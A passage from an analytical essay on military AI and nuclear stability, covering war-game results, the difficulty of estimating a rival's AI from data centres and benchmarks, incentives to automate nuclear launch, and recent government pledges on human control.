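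According to RAND, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, and Wong said the machines escalated in ways that people hadn't expected and couldn't manage. The sequence of moves suggests that speed was only part of the problem. The Americans had time to puzzle over the one-ship blockade, and the United States and Japan chose to sink the submarine even though they mostly left decisions to humans. Misunderstanding an AI's plan and thinking it safe to destroy unmanned systems seem to have contributed at least as much to the escalation. RAND would have needed a second game without autonomous weapons to separate these causes.

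The researchers drew a more useful distinction between who decides and who is in danger. Escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and mostly machines are on the battlefield, as on the American and Japanese side, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are on the battlefield. China came close to the riskier arrangement by following its AI's advice while relying on a crewed submarine. The disadvantage of the safer arrangement was that it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves.

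### Fewer reprisals, more incidents

RAND's game ended in a battle between fleets, whereas Lin-Greenberg's drone teams stayed calm. Both results are plausible because they concern different parts of a crisis. Lin-Greenberg asked how people respond to the loss of one remotely piloted aircraft. His game ended with that response, so no opponent could take advantage of a mild one. In RAND's game the opponents kept playing, and uncrewed weapons gave them more targets they could attack without killing anyone.

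Uncrewed weapons can make each incident safer and still leave the whole crisis just as dangerous. Suppose two navies with crewed aircraft have two violent incidents in a crisis, each with a 30% chance of leading to a serious battle. The chance of at least one battle is 51%. With drones, the risk from each incident might fall to 5%, but if both sides become careless and have fifteen incidents, the chance of at least one battle is about 54%.

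Lin-Greenberg himself expects that repeated attacks on drones could draw a stronger response, particularly from a country with few drones to spare. In his later book, described in MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, he says drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". These intermediate steps could give leaders more chances to stop a conflict from escalating, or make them more willing to begin escalating.

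People also controlled his drones and decided how to respond to their loss. If the escorts on the next flight had been free to fire on their own, a Katunian crew could have died before any team finished its thirty-minute discussion.

### Delegating because the rival might have

If autonomous weapons make crises harder to control, governments have a good reason to keep a person in charge of firing. *When Speed Kills* (Horowitz, 2019) examines how these weapons could affect deterrence by speeding up war and reducing human control over it. Speed can help the side that has it, but Horowitz warns in NTI's *Risky Business* that a country fighting at machine speed can also lose more quickly. A government that fears a quick defeat may therefore let its weapons fire without human approval, even if it would rather keep a person in charge.

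Suppose that two fleets have equally good missiles, and that a ship takes twenty seconds to fire if an officer must approve and two seconds if not. A government that lets its ships fire without approval has an expected loss of 5 from accidents, whatever its rival does. A government that requires approval loses nothing if its rival also requires it, but loses 50 if its rival doesn't. If q is the chance that the rival has dropped the requirement, keeping it has an expected loss of 50q, so dropping it is better once q is above 10%. Both governments would prefer that neither dropped it, but each would do so on a fairly small suspicion that the other had.

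That suspicion is hard to remove because the difference lies in the software. Satellites can count ships and missile launchers, but nobody can tell by looking whether two identical ships have different settings. Inspectors could check the setting in port, but the crew could change it after the inspectors left. Horowitz describes the programming as opaque, which adds to the general uncertainty about what military AI can do.

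Secrecy also weakens the signals that RAND's players tried to send. Lonergan thinks autonomy could make threats more credible if a government can show its adversary that its weapons are autonomous, but she notes that governments have strong reasons to keep their capabilities secret. She also warns that delegation can undermine reassurance, since a rival may not know whether anyone can still call the weapons off. A captain who sees a fully autonomous warship might turn back, but he might also fire first.

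### From a fast war to a nuclear one

In his 2026 article, Horowitz extends the argument to nuclear weapons. A government that expects to lose a conventional war within hours may adopt launch on warning or pre-delegation because it fears it won't have time for a reasoned decision. A false alarm or a broken radio link could then start a nuclear war more easily, even if no AI is involved in the launch.

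Burgess Laird, who worked on RAND's war-game report, describes another danger in *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (RAND, 2020). He imagines NATO trying to drive a Russian invasion force out of the Baltic states in about 2030. Swarms of autonomous weapons attack air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory on the Baltic coast. NATO regards this as an ordinary part of a conventional campaign, but Russia's nuclear forces depend on some of the air-defence and command networks under attack. Moscow might conclude that NATO was about to disarm it, and use nuclear weapons while it still could.

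Horowitz also gives reasons not to be too alarmed. Countries already know that they might lose a conventional war, and their nuclear plans allow for it. The Center for Global Security Research's *Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026) includes one such scenario, in which Russia moves into a Baltic state, starts to lose, and makes limited use of nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Planning for defeat doesn't make nuclear use less likely, but a government with a plan wouldn't have to invent a response in a panic. A country could also lose its whole tank army in a few days and still have all its missile submarines.

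That reassurance holds only if conventional attacks don't hit nuclear forces or their communications. Horowitz accepts that command systems shared by conventional and nuclear forces complicate his argument, because even a purely conventional war could then put nuclear weapons at risk.

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine launched more than a hundred small drones from trucks deep inside Russia and destroyed or damaged several long-range bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, although its published doctrine allows their use in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear forces' ability to retaliate. The bombers are the least important part of those forces, and Russia still had its land-based missiles, its submarines and the means to send them orders. An autonomous swarm that cut those communications, perhaps because its software had misclassified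 a command post as an ordinary radio station, would give Moscow much more reason to fear that it was about to lose its ability to retaliate.

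## Overestimating a rival's AI

Moscow could come to the same fear without losing any command posts if it believed NATO's software could find every link between its leaders and its missiles and cut them all at once. Governments act on what they think a rival can do, and they have unusually little evidence about what a rival's AI can do.

### Counting cooling towers

Satellites can't count programs the way they count missiles, and an overnight update can change what every copy of a targeting program can do. AI Frontiers notes that outsiders can estimate little about a rival's AI beyond its data centres.

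Data centres are easier to assess because their chips turn electricity into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Its analysts counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite photographs to estimate how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably inside. Coloured ghosting around the fans in one image showed that they were turning. The analysts left out one group of buildings that looked nearly identical to the rest because it had few cooling towers.

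They concluded that the site had the computing power of about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their 90% range ran from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3% to 12% of Colossus 2 if the figure for Colossus is right. That range is wide, but even its upper end is far below parity. Outsiders can also predict some of the site's growth. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of data centres, the site will probably reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. Epoch has also estimated the output of whole companies. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by their performance and expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

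None of this shows what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better information, for example from rules that make sellers check who their customers are. A data center in Inner Mongolia would look the same from above whether its chips were used to train a model to find submarines or to help children with their homework.

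### Test scores

Outsiders can test a rival's AI directly if its makers release it. In April 2026, CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen (CAISI 2026). By DeepSeek's own reported results, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished, it was about eight months behind.

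The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. In one mathematics contest, DeepSeek's model scored 96% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99%. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, they scored 44% and 78%. A test is of little use for comparing the best models when they all score close to 100%. CAISI also has an interest in the result because it belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

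In autumn 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at around 3%, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. Both could be true, because a few points on an easy test can represent many months of progress. A defence minister who read only one of these articles would get a very different idea of the balance of power from one who read only the other.

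Neither number predicts performance in war. A model that rewrites programs well may still fail to detect a missile truck under a tarpaulin. AI Frontiers also points out that no two wars are alike, so data from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan may be a poor guide to the next conflict.

The organisations that know most also have reasons to keep quiet. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading American AI company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version, because it could have helped other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to interpret much of that evidence, so a foreign spy who stole the full report would have the same difficulty.

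A weak state can gain by exaggerating its AI, and a general who wants a bigger budget can gain by believing the claim. But secrecy and inattention can also make a rival look weaker than it is. Gul (2026) recalls in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before it wiped $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025.

### From a wrong estimate to a launch computer

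Suppose a government wrongly believes that a rival's AI could find and destroy most of its nuclear weapons. It may become too cautious, and give way in a dispute it could have won or abandon an ally. This strengthens the rival's deterrent without the rival spending more. A government that bluffs about having an automatic launch system hopes for the same effect. Some of this caution is welcome, since states that overestimate each other are slow to attack. But a government that thinks it could be disarmed at any time will probably respond with more than caution.

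A country that overestimates a rival's AI may try to catch up. When the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 did better than Americans expected, commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". AI Frontiers argues that the AI race is especially tense because leaders think even a small lead could be decisive. Much larger gaps in military strength have not always been decisive. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, and its navy still fought the British to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. Few leaders seem willing to accept being that far behind in AI. If they overestimate how much a small lead matters, even a slight overestimate of a rival's lead will make the danger look much greater than it is.

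A frightened government may also attack first. Before 1914, many European leaders believed that railways and quick-firing artillery favoured the attacker, and this belief helped hurry them into war. Both turned out to favour the defender in the trenches. AI Frontiers describes a similar belief about AI today.

The government could instead hand its own launch decisions to a machine, so that an attack on its leaders would no longer prevent retaliation. It might do this long before it considered attacking. Let b be its estimate of the chance that the rival will disarm it. If being disarmed costs 100 and striking first costs 60, Ellsberg's critical risk is 60%, so a first strike pays only if b is above that. Now suppose that automating retaliation would remove the danger completely, but that the machine might fire by mistake, at an average cost of 2. That could mean a 2% chance of a mistaken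 launch leading to a war that costs 100. Waiting costs 100b on average, so automation pays if

100b > 2,

or whenever b is above 2%.

| Estimated chance of being disarmed | Average cost of waiting | Cost of automating | Cost of striking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 60 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 | 60 |
| 65% | 65 | 2 | 60 |

If the true chance is 1%, a government would have to be wildly wrong to put it at 65%. But it could easily put the chance at 5% by mistake, because it cannot see the rival's software, and that is enough to make automation look sensible in a year with no crisis. On these figures, automation also has a lower expected loss than striking first, whatever chance the government assumes, so supporters of automation could honestly call it the peaceful choice.

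The rival may make the same mistake. If both sides automate, each faces an average loss of 2 from its own machine and perhaps another 2 from the other side's. Each would then be accepting an average loss of 4 to avoid one that was really 1.

The example favors automation by assuming that the machine removes the whole danger. If it removed only half, the expected loss from automating would be 2 + 50b, and automating would be worthwhile only if b were above 4%. An AI good enough to find every missile might also be good enough to blind the machine's sensors, which could reduce the benefit to almost zero. And if keeping another submarine at sea cost the equivalent of 1 and gave the same protection, the government would have no reason to automate. Other figures would change the thresholds, but it will always take less evidence to justify a precaution that seems to have small downsides than to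 justify a war.

Whether to strike first also depends on how much the attacker would lose by doing so. AI Frontiers mentions the claims that both George W. Bush's administration and Saddam Hussein made about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. The United States went to war over that overestimate in 2003, but against a country that could not retaliate against American cities. With a loss of 10 instead of 60, striking first would be the better choice above 10%.

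### Bombers, missiles and a computer in Moscow

In July 1955 the Soviet Union flew ten of its new Bison bombers over an air show near Moscow. According to the usual account, the same ten then circled out of sight and came back with eight more, so Western observers counted 28. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred heavy bombers by about 1960. U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet airfields in 1956 and found far fewer bombers than expected, and by about 1960 the actual force was under 200.

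Fear of this "bomber gap" had barely faded when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American analysts predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles within a few years. Ellsberg later wrote that the head of Strategic Air Command believed in August 1961 that the Soviets had a thousand. The next month, satellite photographs brought the official estimate down to between 10 and 25, which was still above the true figure of about four.

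Both episodes are good evidence that a rival's boasts and a country's own fears can produce an arms race. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960, and the United States kept building missiles in large numbers after the gap had disappeared. AI Frontiers says the two imaginary gaps contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. The connection is plausible but indirect. The American build-up left the Soviet Union far behind, and the Soviets put missiles in Cuba partly to catch up.

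Neither the bomber gap nor the missile gap led to a first strike, and they don't prove much about delegation. Eisenhower approved his pre-delegation instructions in the same years because he feared a surprise attack, but he also doubted that the missile gap was real. Better cameras can correct an overestimate of a rival's bombers or missiles, but they may not help with an overestimate of its software.

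The Soviet Union's VRYAN programme, named from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack, used a computer model to compare Soviet power with American power. Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House. The US government released the report in 2015. From about 1979, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, fed the model some 40,000 weighted facts about military, economic and political strength. The model fixed American power at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. KGB analysts thought their country was safe at 60 or above, but in 1984 the score was 45. According to the report, one source said that Soviet leaders would attack within weeks if the score fell below 40.

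KGB officers abroad had orders to look for signs of war, such as lights burning late in government ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, said his colleagues didn't believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

VRYAN is a warning about how a computer can turn a vague fear into a score with a danger line. The score may have been partly right, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. The mistake was to treat that weakness as a sign that the Americans were about to attack. But the programme is not an example of a state overestimating a rival's computers, and the claim that the danger line was 40 depends on one source. Soviet leaders didn't attack when the score was 45, and they got through the false alarm of September 1983 during the same scare. The operators of a modern version that took account of a rival's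 AI would have to invent a number for it.

### Can AI find the submarines?

An overestimate would do most harm if it concerned the submarines and mobile missiles that nuclear states rely on for a second strike.

There is a serious argument that AI could track mobile missile launchers and submarines. On land, Horowitz explains, drones could watch for long periods for the large trucks that carry and launch missiles, while programs combined data from many sensors fast enough to follow the trucks almost in real time. At sea, a navy could place sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to detect passing submarines. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project set out to collect ocean data and train programs to track submarines better than people do. Machine learning suits this work, which is largely picking faint patterns out of a great deal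 of noise.

An attacker that finds a mobile launcher still has to hit it. Suppose the launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive. By then the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was seen, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If a warhead can destroy it from 3 kilometres away, each warhead covers about 28 square kilometres, so the attacker would need around 45 for one launcher. If the missile took ten minutes, the attacker would need about five. Roads and hills would reduce both numbers, but better recognition software wouldn't reduce them much. The attacker would need faster missiles, or a way to send them new coordinates in flight. As Horowitz notes, it would also have to do this for launchers all over a large country at the same time, while the other side was trying to hide them.

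An underwater drone searching for submarines has to be small and quiet and can carry only limited power. If it finds one, it will have trouble reporting it through seawater. Horowitz adds that even to find British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known narrow waters, a navy would need so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

The side that is hiding can also use AI. Lonergan cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help deception more than detection and act as a "fog of war machine". A country could design decoy trucks and false radio traffic specifically to fool a rival's detection programs.

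The 2026 war with Iran offers some practical evidence. AI Frontiers describes Iranian crews trying to fire hidden missiles and drones before American drones could find and destroy them. This went on for months, despite the AI on the American side. Those missiles were conventional, and American drones could presumably fly over Iran more easily than over Russia or China, so finding nuclear missiles would probably be harder.

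An attacker would also have to find nearly everything. If a country has ten submarines at sea and its rival has an independent 90% chance of tracking each, the rival has only a 35% chance of finding all ten, and one survivor could destroy many cities. But the chances may not be independent. If the rival has discovered a sound that every submarine of that type makes, it may find all ten at once. And a country that keeps a single submarine at sea, as Britain often does, would face a 90% chance of losing it.

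On present evidence, large and varied forces can probably still hide, while small ones are at greater risk of being found. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. But a government can't easily check whether this has happened. A captain who hears nothing behind him may be alone, or he may be followed by something very quiet. If his government puts the chance that he is being followed at 5%, that estimate is above the 2% threshold at which automation looked worthwhile.

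### What players did with a secret weapon

Governments can overrate their own technology too, and war games suggest that this is more likely to make them attack. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, ran the games mentioned earlier, in which many players hacked an opponent's nuclear command system. The 580 players formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over one of its border regions. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

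Some teams had a cyberattack that would probably stop the neighbour from launching. Others learned that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. A third group was in both positions, and a fourth in neither. The descriptions of the two weapons used almost the same words and were equally vague about how long the effect would last.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 21% of the teams that had the cyberattack and no vulnerability of their own used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of the teams with both. No team without the cyberattack did. In the second scenario, 82% of the teams with only the cyberattack launched it, as did 92% of the teams that were also vulnerable. Over 30% of the teams without the cyberattack included one in their plans anyway. Many teams treated the cyberattack as an opening for air strikes or other attacks on the neighbour's nuclear forces.

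Among players who were only vulnerable, about 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said their vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. One reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real".

Yet many teams responded to the weakness by giving authority to junior commanders or to machines. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another authorised lower-level commanders to fire nuclear weapons if the neighbour merely hacked the command system, and told the neighbour so. No team struck first out of fear of being disarmed, but that fear led some to give up control, which is close to what the example with the two thresholds predicts.

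The evidence is limited. With around thirty teams in each group, 21% is only about six teams. No opponent responded to the plans, and Schneider and colleagues deliberately made the cyberattack more powerful than a real one would probably be. The cyberattack was also a hacking tool, not an AI system. But a secret program for tracking submarines would resemble it in the ways that matter, because its owner couldn't fully test it and would be tempted to use it before the other side found a defence. Schneider and colleagues recommend building command networks with no central point that an attacker could disable, so that nobody could be confident such an attack would work.

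### Sabotage as a policy

One well-known proposal would depend on estimates of a rival's AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would endanger its rivals so much that they would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks on the model's training and, if these failed, bomb the data centres. Since every state would expect this, none should try to race ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed.

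Deterrence by sabotage resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A government that relies on nuclear retaliation can wait until a bomb has exploded. Sabotage has to happen before the rival builds a superintelligence, so a government that relies on it must judge how close the rival is.

Lonergan doubts that anyone can do this well. She argues that a state can't make a clear threat against something it can't describe, and that it has no reliable sign that a rival is about to succeed. A rival that expects an enormous advantage may also be willing to accept the sabotage. She adds that the proposal assumes that there is a sharp line between having superintelligence and not having it, and that armed forces could quickly use it. She thinks states have a better chance of deterring particular uses of military AI.

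Lonergan concedes that threats against power supplies, data centres and chips could influence a rival. Outsiders can also count these, which helps the proposal somewhat. If satellites showed that a data centre in Inner Mongolia had doubled in size, however, the United States would know where to aim a cyberattack but not whether there was any reason for one.

Supporters could answer that sabotage doesn't require certainty because the attacker would lose much less than in a war. In the earlier example, if sabotage carried a loss of 5 and removed the danger, it would be worthwhile whenever the attacker's belief in the danger exceeded 5%. But such a low threshold would also lead to many attacks on harmless projects, and the loss would stay at 5 only if the victim didn't retaliate. Bombing a data centre on another nuclear power's territory could easily lead to losses as great as those from the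 first strike it was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When a high estimate comes true

According to Horowitz, people's trust in a new technology tends to change in three stages. At first they expect more than it can deliver, and automation bias is at its worst. Then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, even though it keeps improving. Eventually experience brings their expectations into line with what it can do, which he calls calibration.

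Trusting a technology too little can also do harm. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns to breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked, and this probably hurt their army. A warning officer who distrusted a good program might ignore it when it correctly identified a false alarm. Horowitz nevertheless thinks that a little too much doubt could help protect against automation bias in detecting missile attacks.

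His stages describe how people see technology they can use and learn about. An army can run exercises with its own AI and watch it fail, but it usually sees only what a rival chooses to display. It may therefore overestimate a rival's AI for much longer than its own. After an accident, a government could lose faith in its own targeting software but still fear its rival's, because the rival had kept its accidents secret.

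Calibration also takes time, and AI may improve too quickly for it to keep up. METR measures models by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which are mostly software. If a rival's models kept up that pace, an estimate of double their true task length would become accurate in under four months, and an estimate of four times the true length in a little over seven.

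Specialists have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. On 14 January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best models would manage software tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already felt much too conservative. By November, according to Kinniment and colleagues, public models had reached up to 27 hours on newer and harder tasks. The March measurement had a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of twelve, even though the professional testers could use the model freely. An intelligence agency estimating the ability of a secret military model could be much further off in either direction.

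Underestimating a rival can be as dangerous as overestimating it. In the threshold example, if the true chance of being disarmed were 10% and the government put it at 1%, it would do nothing and face an average loss of 10. A submarine that enters service in the 2030s may still be on patrol in the 2060s, so its designers would be foolish to assume that the AI used to hunt for it will be no better than today's.

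Progress will probably be uneven, however. Programs that break into computer networks or combine satellite images could improve as fast as other software. But the underwater drones that track submarines still need batteries, and better software won't help them send radio signals through a hundred metres of seawater. A government should therefore be quicker to believe that a rival can now hack its command system than that the rival can track all its submarines.

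A government can also prepare for a stronger rival without knowing exactly how strong it is. It can add hidden submarines, decoys and backup communication lines, which would help against a stronger rival and would mostly be a waste of money if the estimate of the rival's strength proved too high. An automated launch system built because of the same estimate could start a war even if the estimate was wrong.

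## Which states would delegate, and whether a ban can hold

A government that badly overestimates a rival's AI may still refuse to let a machine make its own launch decision. AI Frontiers argues that every government will refuse, because using nuclear weapons will always be a political choice and leaders don't give up such choices. If so, a ban on automated launch should be easy to agree on and would make little difference. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour when the UN General Assembly demanded human control in December 2025.

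### Why leaders might never do it

AI Frontiers suggests that an American president wouldn't let an AI system choose a Supreme Court justice, a far less important decision than whether to start a nuclear war. Autocrats guard their power even more closely. Under China's "chairman responsibility system", only Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a nuclear launch. Voters would object too. Only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time", so a president who proposed trusting it with launch decisions might soon lose office.

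Armed forces have their own reasons not to delegate nuclear decisions to machines. They use AI mostly for support work such as medicine and logistics. In combat they want it to find and hit moving targets repeatedly, whereas nuclear targets are mostly large and planners usually choose them in advance. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects published by the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions, though the military would be unlikely to publish its most secret projects. Horowitz adds that militaries like to keep full control of weapons that can cause mass destruction. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said the new B-21 bomber would have a crew because "I like the man in the loop," particularly for the nuclear mission.

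AI also remains open to manipulation, because engineers have found it very hard to make programs resist false data from a rival.

These reasons make delegation unlikely in most countries in most years. But the argument about power applies mainly to leaders who would lose a choice while alive. A system like Perimeter acts after the leader is dead or out of contact, so he gives up little power by having one. Eisenhower presumably valued his authority as much as any president, yet he let officers use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. American voters couldn't object, because they learned of his instructions only decades later. The danger of manipulation applies most to learned models, so it might lead a frightened government to choose a crude fixed trigger instead of giving up on automation.

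The Cold War record offers some support for AI Frontiers. Leaders who feared decapitation delegated launch authority to people, and Marshal Akhromeev apparently rejected the fully automatic trigger his engineers offered.

### What could change a leader's mind

Schwartz and Horowitz describe three situations in which automating nuclear launch decisions might look rational. A government may fear that a stronger nuclear power will kill its leaders. It may expect to lose a conventional war too quickly to make a considered decision. Or it may already be losing a conventional war and want to coerce its opponent with the threat of an automatic launch.

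Horowitz adds a fourth motive, distrust of one's own officers. Autocrats often protect themselves from coups by promoting loyal officers over able ones and by setting up rival forces to watch the army. Such a leader would be afraid to give a general permission to launch nuclear weapons. Ordinary soldiers who secretly opposed the regime might also refuse an order. A leader with these fears might prefer a machine, because it has no political ambitions and doesn't refuse orders.

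A leader who distrusts his officers has a reason to automate how his orders are transmitted and executed, but not the decision to launch. Even this limited automation would remove the crews who might refuse to act on a mistaken order. If he also fears a decapitation strike, he has a reason to automate the decision itself, because the alternative is to leave it to a deputy he may not trust.

Horowitz's main prediction is that the more confident a state is that its weapons will survive an attack, preserving its second-strike capability, the less reason it has to accept the risks of AI in its nuclear forces. He says this holds only if other things are equal, and that the evidence will come in the years ahead.

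The prediction is reassuring for the United States. Horowitz thinks confidence in American forces may be one reason senior officials have sounded unenthusiastic about putting AI at the centre of nuclear operations. Not everyone shares that confidence. Lowther and McGiffin, for example, proposed an American dead hand.

Russia has many missiles on submarines and trucks, so it should have little need for automation to survive an attack. But Horowitz suggests that its interest in uncrewed nuclear submarines and bombers could arise because its conventional forces are weaker than those of the United States, which may make it rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. If so, Russia's most likely motive is coercion, as in the imagined invasion of Estonia.

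Horowitz names North Korea as a state that might feel highly vulnerable and so be more tempted to automate launch. This fits a law North Korea passed in September 2022, which orders a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance if an attack endangers the command system. The law doesn't specify a machine, and officers could carry it out under pre-delegated orders. As far as outsiders know, North Korea has no satellites that detect missile launches, so an automatic system there would probably have to rely on detecting explosions and lost contact. This inference is worrying because it suggests that the state with the strongest motive to automate might also have the worst sensors.

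Horowitz mentions Pakistan more tentatively. He probably includes it because India has larger conventional forces and a missile can fly between the two countries in a few minutes. But Pakistan's army largely controls the weapons itself, so it has less reason to distrust the officers who would fire them. It could also pre-delegate launch authority to those officers.

Horowitz doesn't apply the prediction to China himself, so doing so takes more inference. Schwartz and Horowitz expect China's arsenal to grow from roughly 600 warheads to around 1,500 by 2035, which should make its leaders more confident and less interested in automation. But if only one man can order a launch, an enemy could try to prevent retaliation by killing him, which is a reason to automate. Horowitz also says that Leninist governments such as China's tend not to set up rival armies, and that this makes them more prone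 to using AI to centralise control. But that could simply mean using AI to transmit Xi's orders faster and more faithfully, without letting it decide whether to launch.

### What governments have promised

Most of the existing promises concern human control in general terms, and they differ in what they cover.

| Commitment | Who made it | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, July 2022 | Britain, France, United States | Human control of actions critical to informing and carrying out nuclear decisions | Political statement |
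| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | United States | A human in the loop for the same actions | Policy that a later government can change |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | United States, China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Section 1638 of the defence act for 2025 | United States | Human action in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in law |
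| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons | Human control and oversight where AI enters nuclear command systems | Not binding |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | United States, China | Human involvement in major military action | Political statement |

The American review commits the United States to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment beyond the order itself to the warnings and analysis behind it. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision, so a president could comply with it while relying entirely on a machine's account of the attack.

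Section 1638 comes closest to a legal ban. AI Frontiers summarises it as calling for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. The statute states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act before a president's nuclear order takes effect, but it sets no penalty. A bill that Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced in 2023 would have gone further by barring federal spending on nuclear launches without meaningful human control. It did not pass before that Congress ended.

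Horowitz lists France, China, Britain and the United States as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. His list omits Russia. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, the president decides on nuclear use, which seems to rule out an automatic launch, but the doctrine does not mention AI. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces told a newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty.

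Russia also voted against the UN resolution, as did the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, according to the United Nations record of the vote. The resolution passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* reports that China, India and Pakistan abstained. The British, French and American votes are odd, because the resolution's demand was so close to those states' own promise of 2022. They may have objected to the text around the demand, since the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. They may also have preferred a promise in their own words to one that other states could hold them to.

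Diplomacy among larger groups of states made little progress in 2026. The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, ended on 22 May without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) gives wording about Iran as a major reason and notes that this was the third failure in a row. The association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) reports that the conference also took no action on AI and nuclear weapons. On 4 December the 75 parties to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control of weapons. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reported that all nine nuclear states had boycotted the meeting.

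The United States and China got further. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes two versions from him, one that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes and another that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions".

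Only the second version would allow a drone to fire by itself in a skirmish. Neither version mentions nuclear weapons, although launching one is surely a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

After a summit in Beijing in May, Trump said he had received a very positive response on denuclearisation, but the Chinese foreign minister's statement did not mention nuclear arms control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. This is also a reason to wait for a fuller Chinese account. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

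### What a promise can leave out

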